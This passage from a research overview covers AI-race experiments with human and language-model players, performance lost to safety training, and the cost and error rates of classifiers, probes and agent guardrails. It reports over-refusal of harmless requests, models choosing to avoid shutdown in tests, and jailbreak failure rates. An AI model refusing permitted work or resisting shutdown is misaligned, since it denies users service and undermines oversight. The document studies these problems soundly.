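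These results favour concentration, but they don't show whether a leader with no close rival would use its freedom well. They also depend on everyone being able to see who is ahead, but companies use new models internally before they release them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer delay before release lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking an agreement to go slowly more tempting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes into speed.

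Theorists disagree about whether a greater danger makes companies more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't necessarily do so if a catastrophe would hit everyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys a powerful AI first, and a company expects its rival to deploy if it waits. The company faces the same risk either way, so only the prize for deploying first affects its choice, however large the catastrophe would be. Tan suggests restoring the incentive to wait by making the company that deploys liable for the damage or by sharing the prize.

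The cancellation holds only if waiting is useless. If one company's restraint leads the other to wait or take more care, the danger affects the decision again. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that high risk rules out racing and low risk sustains it. A company's beliefs about its rivals may therefore affect its safety budget as much as its beliefs about AI do.

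### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the racing model on people. They recruited participants through the website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338 of them, who played in pairs. Each player represented a company in a technological race and chose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. SAFE moved the company forward 1 step, and UNSAFE moved it forward 1.5 steps.

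Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had taken more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and the players shared the prize if they tied.

The winner, but not the losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who made a third of their moves unsafely had a 20% risk.

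With moves worth 1 and 1.5 steps, the short-race model of Han and colleagues predicts unsafe play at 10% and 60% and safe play at 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a milder prediction, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. But the two groups played about equally safely from the second round on, with unsafe moves making up 55.8% of the average player's choices in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The data also did not support their other registered hypothesis, that people's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict their moves.

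The rules of the game may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In every group, a player whose rival made only safe moves could expect to earn much more by making one unsafe move. If both players make nine safe moves, they tie and each gets 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe move instead, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, one unsafe move in nine creates a setback risk of only 10%, so the player can expect about 99 units.

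The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the model predicted. Its players were unsafe 64.0% of the time. This differs significantly from the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The groups differed in these respects. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

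Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because a search through many possible patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to move unsafely if their rival had done so in the previous round. In one regression, their odds of moving unsafely were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. The association is weaker in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, and it just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

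There is less evidence that falling behind, which gave the paper its title, led players to move unsafely. In the simplest regression that includes position, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to do so. The expected effect appears when the regression lets the effect of position vary with both players' last moves. If both had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out how the player began the game (p = 0.11). If the player's own last move was unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed.

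A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices, because players who act unsafely move faster and tend to be ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows what caused a particular move.

### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, compared with 56% for people. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk; its figures for people start from the second round.

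| Player | Unsafe moves at 10% risk | At 60% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply. It was unsafe on almost every move at 10% and on almost none at 90%, and its average of 33% unsafe moves implies that it was also safe at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of this game predicts 99%, 98% and 2% unsafe moves at the three levels if players strongly favour whatever pays best, but neither people nor any of these language models behaved that way.

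GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the rival's last move, which best predicted what people did, was a weak predictor of the model's next move. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. A language model is therefore a poor substitute for a varied group of human players, even when its average is close to theirs.

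The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe on 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano on 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of rivals, although racing models suggest it would. The test is weak, however, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and there was no matching race with two.

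The instructions given to a model affected its play more than the number of rivals did. Pham and colleagues told each model what sort of executive it was playing, and changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The two results are not really comparable, because the description given to a model works more like an instruction than a personality trait. Still, they suggest that the designer of a simulated race between language models can get almost any level of safety by asking for it.

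It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore describe their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested.

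### What a £2 prize can show about companies

The human participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, so a setback cost them only a little money they had just won. For a company, a serious failure could mean lawsuits or bankruptcy, and losing the race could be just as costly. The participants, recruited on Prolific, chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, but that is no good reason to expect a company to choose it at the same rate.

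It is hard to guess whether the players were more or less careful than a company would be. They were anonymous, could not talk to each other and had no reputation or regulator to worry about, all of which probably made them less careful. But an unsafe move could directly endanger only the player who made it. A company can leave part of the damage to its users or the public, so it may have less reason for caution than the players had.

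The players also knew from the instructions exactly how much risk each move added, and the button for the risky choice was labelled UNSAFE. In a company, people argue over whether a shortcut is dangerous at all. Much of the disagreement between Shlegeris's two kinds of developer is about the size of the risk, and the game removes that disagreement. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of the racing models than of the safety budget.

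The experiment has some value as a test of the racing models. In these models, competition can make people take risks even if they have no special taste for them, and the players often did so for very little money. The results are also evidence against the idea that a higher private risk is enough to make competitors careful, at least when a small risk can win the whole prize. Finding out how much cost real developers accept requires evidence about their own decisions.

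Games are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how often companies cut corners. Researchers could change one condition at a time, such as whether players can see each other's moves, make binding promises or have to pay for harm to others. They could also have a computer play the rival and randomize its moves and lead. That would show whether a rival's recklessness causes unsafe play, and whether falling behind does.

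## What safety training costs in model performance

Researchers can measure one downside of safety training, lost performance, by giving a model the same tests before and after the training. In theoretical models of AI races, the theorist instead chooses how much safety slows a team.

Safety training can make a model worse at tasks such as mathematics or translation because it adjusts many of the weights the model uses for them. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback, the model's performance fell on standard tests. OpenAI reduced these losses, but did not eliminate them, by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later comparison of remedies. Model merging, which averages the weights from before and after the training, worked best but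 still left a slight loss.

Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as an inevitable result of safety training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues against assuming it is inevitable, because the result depends on how researchers train and test the model. The experiments below support the second view. In one of them, the same model lost 39 percentage points of accuracy under one training recipe and gained one point under another.

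The loss also depends on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Performance at extracting information stayed within five points of its earlier level, while performance got slightly worse at producing a structured data format and much worse at a routing task. Some of the failures were answers in the wrong format, which a careless scorer could mistake for lost ability. The training was not about safety, so the numbers may not carry over to safety training, but any average over several tests still depends on which tests the researchers picked.

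### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues studied three reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Training a model to reason can make it less safe. The ordinary model on which all three were based gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions, while s1.1-32B, one of the reasoning models, gave harmful answers to 60.4%.

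They then trained each reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. Each DirectRefusal example has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain examples include long reasoning before the response. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model (32 billion parameters) | Before: correct / harmful | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
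|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% / 60.4% | 35.4% / 0.8% | 51.5% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 55.6% / 50.7% | 40.4% / 6.3% | 54.5% / 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% / 29.5% | 34.8% / 1.2% | 41.4% / 30.5% |

Training on DirectRefusal's thousand refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but sharply reduced accuracy. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, s1.1's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% of the ordinary model it was built from, which had no reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the same average by only 7 points, to 56.3%, but about half of the harmful answers remained. For LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points and made harmful answers slightly more common.

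The computing was cheap. On eight H200 chips, training s1.1 took 0.167 hours with DirectRefusal and 0.245 hours with SafeChain, whose examples are longer. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that is about $5 and $8. A developer who chose DirectRefusal to save $3 would lose 24 more points of average accuracy than with SafeChain. These figures exclude the work of writing the examples, testing the result and repeating failed runs. Even so, for a company that sells its model for its reasoning ability, the lost performance matters more than the expense of training.

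### Safety lessons in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that much of the damage came from the wording of the examples. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so training on them pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning. The DeepSeek result in the table fits this explanation. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model trained on it lost just one point, or two questions out of 198, but it also became only a little safer.

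To reduce this loss, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The method keeps the original example if the rewrite is too long or comments on the task instead of doing it. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on safety. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered its reasoning average to 18.5% and raised its safety average to 99.5%. With the rewritten examples, it averaged 48.7% on reasoning and 96.3% on safety.

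Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. This is good evidence that rewriting helps, but weaker evidence about why. Rewriting may also replace DirectRefusal's short thoughts with longer ones, and a model trained to think briefly would probably do badly at mathematics no matter who wrote the examples.

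Rewriting the examples recovered some reasoning ability but reduced safety compared with plain examples. In the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with plain examples, but only to 60.1% with rewritten ones. On a test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, 91.6% of answers were safe with plain examples and 82.0% with rewritten ones.

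The best result came from the cheapest set-up. Xie and colleagues compressed the 7-billion-parameter model and trained a small number of added weights on a single RTX A6000, a workstation chip. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, and safety reached 98.7%. Puzzlingly, in the comparison run, which used plain examples, the same set-up left all three safety scores exactly where they had been. A developer should want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

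Training a model on just ten safety examples raised its average safety score from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. But the trained models also refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Before this training, the model had refused none of them. The full version of one dataset, R1-ACT, includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and a model trained on all 959 of its examples refused only 19%. Reasoning tests would not detect this kind of loss, because mathematics problems rarely sound dangerous.

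### Training that protects other skills

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, published in November 2026, change the training itself. Another model, GPT-4o, grades each answer for safety, and the training mixes in mathematics, programming and general questions with answers that a program or a model can check. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that most improves safety, s. Let r be the direction that most improves reasoning. If the product s · r is negative, the step would make reasoning worse, so the method replaces s with

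s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) r

Suppose a model had only two weights, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so s′ = (3, 0). The new step changes the first weight by the same amount but leaves out the change to the second, which would have harmed reasoning. This protection is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

After safety training, the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a model with 7 billion and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion model's average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

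Some individual test scores changed more than these averages. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 on MMLU. Nearly half of the smallest model's gain comes from one more correct answer on a 30-problem contest.

The 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests also rose, from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless examples brought the rate down to 22.3%, while the safety score on two tests fell from 99% to 96%. The safety scores in the paper's main results match those of the version without the extra training, so the small loss of ability was apparently measured on a model that refused almost half of these harmless requests.

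Much of the difference between *SAVeR²* and *Safety Tax* may come from the models and the tests. Xie's and Sun's teams each trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same safety dataset, STAR-1, without any special protection. Xie's model lost 17 points on its reasoning tests, and Sun's lost 4 on a different set. Xie's team also limited each response to 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off some long chains of thought. Even before safety training, their reasoning model scored only 28.7% on one knowledge test, half the score of an ordinary model of similar size.

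Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) describe a much simpler method in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They make 30 slightly different copies of a model by adding random noise to its weights, have another model grade the copies' answers, and shift the original towards the copies that did best. A constant pull back towards the starting weights limits side effects. The method needs no more chip memory than running the model, and it needs only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless.

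Safety training by Latif and colleagues reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9% in a model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. With so few problems, chance could move each score by about 3.5 points in either direction, so the true loss could be several points. The researchers ran the training once, used the same grader for training and testing, and did not test for over-refusal. They had also checked earlier versions on the same test prompts.

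### Adding safety before the model is finished

All of these methods change a model that already exists. *Alignment Pretraining*, from January 2026, instead adds text about well-behaved AI systems to the data a model first learns from. The added text made up about 1% of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each test question described a situation and offered an AI system two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% with the added text, and from 40% to 6% on questions about which the researchers had generated no text. Most of the advantage remained after ordinary safety training. Models then told to be helpful, honest and harmless chose the misaligned action 34% of the time without the added text and 9% with it.

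*Alignment Pretraining* reports that the average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45%, a loss of about a twelfth, and that two of the tests fell by 11 points each. This loss is larger than the paper suggests by calling it a minimal safety tax. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to chance. The loss is also hard to compare with those from refusal training, because picking the better of two described actions is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

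Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $80,000 at the same assumed $4 an hour. Adding the new text only near the end of training is far cheaper. The researchers tested this by continuing a model's training on one billion tokens, half of them new text about AI and half repeated from its earlier data. If computing grows in proportion to the amount of text, this takes about 36 chip-hours, or less than $150, plus the cost of generating the text. After further training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on the new text throughout, and its average ability score was 47%.

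### The cost in other languages

A developer that tests only in English can miss part of the performance lost to safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, from August 2026, compares four open-weight models with versions of the same models with most refusals removed. Both versions answered 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful. The "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons won by the version with fewer refusals, counting ties as half, so 50% means the two were equally helpful.

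| Model | Safety cost in other languages minus English (points) | The same, for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, speakers of other languages consistently bear a higher cost, but this holds clearly for only two of the four families. A higher "cost" also doesn't always mean that users are worse off with the safety-trained version. Gemma's averages were about 17% in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained version in both. Its users in Korea or Vietnam still benefited from that version, but less than English speakers did.

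For Gemma and Qwen2.5, most or all of the gap disappeared on ordinary requests that did not sound dangerous. On requests near sensitive topics, refusals explained only part of the gap. Often both versions answered, but the safety-trained one gave fewer practical steps or covered less, which a developer would not notice by counting refusals.

The paper suggests that Qwen3's result, which looks good for its users outside English, arises because the model's safety training takes effect less often in those languages. The paper's figures give this limited support. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and Thai, 7.0% in Arabic and 3.5% in Chinese. Only Korean, at 10.2%, had a much higher rate than English.

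A company that serves customers in several languages should compare models in each one, using harmless requests close to the sensitive topics its customers ask about. A bank in Seoul that chose Gemma based on English tests could get a worse assistant than it expected. An automatic judge makes such comparisons affordable. When GPT-5-mini and a native speaker both picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93% of the time in the three languages checked. But translating prompts and paying a native speaker to check them costs about the same for every language, so the expense is hardest to justify for languages with few customers.

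### Who can get the cheap version

The table compares what each method needs. The changes in ability come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Change in ability (points) | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal examples (Huang and colleagues) | −7 to −31 | 1,000 examples, 10 to 15 minutes on eight H200 chips |
| Rewritten examples (Xie and colleagues) | −16 to +1 | An existing safety dataset, one workstation chip in the smallest set-up |
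| Noisy copies (Latif and colleagues) | −0.5 | 30 prompts, a strong model to grade 90,000 answers |
| Graded answers with protected reasoning (Sun and colleagues) | −1 to +1 | Eight H200 chips, or 1,024 Ascend chips for the largest model; a grader; varied training data; specialist staff |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | −2 to −4 | 20,000 H100-hours, or a late start with suitable earlier training data |

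Every method requires access to the model's weights. A company that pays to use a model through an online interface cannot use any of them unless the provider offers further training, and it bears any performance loss caused by the provider's safety training.

Rewritten examples are the easiest method for a small team with a downloaded model, because the data is public, the rewriting takes a short prompt, and the training is ordinary. Noisy copies are also simple to program, but the grading could cost more than the chips. If each judgement cost half a cent, 90,000 of them would cost $450, which most companies can afford and which is far less than an engineer's weekly pay.

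The method with protected reasoning requires more expertise than money, at least for small models. Developers have to design the grades, choose prompts of suitable difficulty, collect problems with checkable answers and keep an unstable training process under control. When Sun and colleagues picked the prompts at random, training never stabilized. Most companies also could not use the method at 671 billion parameters, because it took 1,024 chips.

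Late-stage alignment pretraining takes little compute, but the experiment repeated some of the model's earlier training data to help preserve its skills. The original developer has that data, while a downstream developer usually has only the weights and would have to use substitute data without knowing how well it matches the original. Developers that train their own models can also mix safety examples with the rest of the training data from the start, so they are probably best placed to keep the loss in performance small.

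It is harder to say whether the losses at frontier labs are small. None of these experiments compares a frontier lab's current model before and after its own safety training, and most of the models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. In Xie and colleagues' work, training on plain refusal examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 39 points and the 32-billion-parameter model's by 21. This might mean that larger models lose less, but one of the four tests differed between the two models. Most of the tests also consist of short questions with one correct answer, so a model could keep its score on all of them and still become worse at a two-day programming job or a delicate conversation with a patient.

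A small team has to test its own product. It can train a model to refuse for a few dollars of computing, but a drop from 90% to 89% on the task its customers pay for is hard to detect. If the team tests separate random samples of requests before and after training, it needs about 15,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same requests both times reduces the number, but the team often still needs thousands, and someone has to check the answers.

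## What run-time filters cost in computing and wrongly refused requests

A classifier does not change the weights of the model it monitors, so it cannot make the model worse at mathematics. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer, usually while the model is still generating it. Both require extra computing, and either can add delay if the system holds text back until the classifier has scored it. If the classifier flags a harmless request, the user gets a refusal, a partial answer or, in some products, an answer from a weaker model.

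Developers can trade computing against wrongly refused requests. A classifier scores each text, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A larger classifier usually tells the two apart better but takes more computing.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built its first system of this kind. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of both. They then used these examples to train one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. The prototype was strict enough to refuse about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product.

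An improved version used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It stopped more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

The 23.7% is an estimate based on prices. An average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output. Anthropic then charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet, and $0.80 per million input tokens for Haiku. At those prices, Sonnet cost 6.7 cents per exchange and the classifiers added 1.6 cents, or about 24%. Nearly all of the 1.6 cents paid for reading the long input. If a user sent 600 tokens and received 600, the same classifiers would add only about 9%. The prototype's classifiers were as large as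 the model they guarded, and by the same method they would have added about 89%.

The 0.38-point increase corresponds to 19 of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic describes it as not statistically significant. The classifiers in this test covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to a broader list that included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. A developer that wants to cover several dangers should therefore expect more refusals than the better-known 0.38-point figure suggests.

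### A cheap check before an expensive one

The successor came a year later, in January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built it in three steps.

A single "exchange classifier" first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers. It reads the answer together with the request, so it catches cases in which each looks harmless on its own. Testers found serious failures about half as often per attempt, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair.

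The second step was to put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier needs about a third as much computing per exchange, reads everything and passes on roughly 10% of exchanges. Together, the two use about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much computing as running the larger classifier on everything. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable, because each one only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. With newer models and more efficient software, this system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier.

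The small classifier that read everything accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. In the third step, the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already produces while processing the text. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to block. The computation in the example falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

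| System | Computing (old pair = 100) | Serious failures found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 380 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 360 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 500 |

The final system uses about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). The 3.5% is a share of the computing used by the old pair of classifiers, not by the guarded model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computing as the guarded model on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The two figures are consistent, because if the old classifiers added 23.7% to the model's computing, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%.

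It is less certain that the system that uses the least computing is also the safest. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's failure rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance and used little more computing than the probe alone. But a lab may still choose to use far more computing on filters. OpenAI runs a model that reasons about whether content breaks its policies, and according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this work has accounted for up to 16% of total computing in some launches.

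### Refusals per million

A refusal rate of 0.38% means 3,800 refusals per million, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. These rates come from different tests, so the 87% drop that Anthropic reports is not a like-for-like comparison. The 0.38% is an increase measured on conversations, which can contain many requests, with a classifier for chemical weapons. The 0.05% is a share of requests over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with a classifier for a wider range of weapons. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the old pair of classifiers refused 730 requests per million, so the final system reduced refusals by about a third. Its probe added some refusals, since both intermediate systems refused fewer than 400 per million.

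The rate counts everything the system flagged, including any real attempts to get help with a weapon, so not all 500 are mistakes. It excludes refusals that come from the model's own safety training.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. Sharma and colleagues collected 1,000 conversations about chemistry from a public dataset. The model itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. If one request in a hundred is about chemistry, blocking 3.4% of those requests adds only 0.034 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so a lab that tracks only the overall rate could lose its chemists without noticing.

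Later safeguards have intervened more often, and still much more on some tasks than on others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it tuned the classifiers cautiously and sent flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers' experiences varied widely by test, and that on ProgramBench the weaker model took over every time. A substitute answer is a smaller loss than a refusal if the weaker model can do the job, but customers who pay for the stronger model may disagree.

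Raising a filter's threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms, but the filter also misses more harmful requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. At the lower of two thresholds, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and 5.7% of 750 harmless questions about cybersecurity. The higher threshold reduced these rates to 0.09% and 2.0%, but it also reduced the share of harmful cybersecurity requests that the probe caught from 79% to 68%.

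### Delay and spare chips

A probe adds very few operations, but a host also has to fit it into the software that serves the model. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect of doing this with Beam, which uses 23 billion parameters for each token, and a probe with about 350,000 parameters. They ran Beam on four chips and released each piece of text only after the probe had scored it.

With 64 people using the model at once and the probe sharing one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first piece of text rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few people would notice the extra tenth of a second in a chat, but an agent that calls the model a hundred times in a row would finish about ten seconds later.

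Moving the probe to a fifth chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but that figure excludes the price of the chip. Five chips produced slightly less text than four had without the probe, so output per chip fell by about 20%. Unless the fifth chip can also do other work, it is cheaper for the probe to share the original four, and the main benefit of the extra chip is speed.

### The same filter on a large and a small model

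A separate classifier takes the same amount of computing whatever model it guards. Cunningham and colleagues use the common rule of thumb that processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. By this rule, a classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token. A model with 400 billion parameters takes about 800 billion, so the classifier adds 1% to the computing needed per token. If the model also has 4 billion parameters, the classifier adds 100%.

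The table converts this into dollars for three hosts with the same traffic, assuming that serving the smallest model costs $1,000 a month. The last column also assumes that a probe with negligible cost passes on 5.5% of the text.

| Parameters in the model | Serving the model | Classifier reads everything | Classifier reads 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | $100,000 | $1,000 (1%) | $55 (0.06%) |
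| 40 billion | $10,000 | $1,000 (10%) | $55 (0.6%) |
| 4 billion | $1,000 | $1,000 (100%) | $55 (5.5%) |

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count. The rule somewhat overstates the overhead of a classifier that only processes text, because chips process text more efficiently than they generate it. That is why the overhead of the prototype's classifiers, which were the same size as their model, was 89% by price even though they processed all the text.

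The host of the small model could choose a smaller classifier, but it would probably make more mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions when they caught the same share of harmful requests. The host might also reasonably decide that a small model contains too little information about weapons to need this filter. That argument is weaker for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which a small model can give as easily as a large one.

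A probe would help the small host most, cutting the extra cost from 100% to 5.5%. For the largest model, it would save less than 1% of the bill, though that is still a lot of money on a frontier lab's bill.

### Guardrails for agents that use a computer

The filters described so far check text once or twice per request. An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing may take dozens of actions on one task, and a guardrail that checks each action before it happens adds a delay every time.

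*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) tested a guardrail of this type. For each proposed action, a second model predicts the immediate effects and any trouble the action might cause later, then checks both against written safety rules. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose a different action. The table compares SafePred with simpler methods and with HarmonyGuard, an earlier guardrail that judges only the current action. SafePred-8B is a version with a much smaller second model.

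| Guardrail | Tasks within the safety rules | Tasks completed | Average tokens | Delay (none = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 133,000 | 1.0 |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 116,000 | 1.0 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 159,000 | 3.0 |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 248,000 | 3.0 |
| SafePred-8B | 94% | 23% | 224,000 | 2.7 |

SafePred used 86% more tokens than the unguarded agent and took three times as long. It also completed more tasks, partly because the second model's advice helps with planning, so per completed task it used only about 17% more tokens and took not quite twice as long. Chen and colleagues call the added computing reasonable given the gain in safety. That may be true for a task that runs overnight, but a person waiting at the screen would probably find the delay too long.

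General safety instructions cost almost nothing to run and prevented more than half of the rule violations, but the agent completed fewer tasks, a loss that does not appear in the computing bill.

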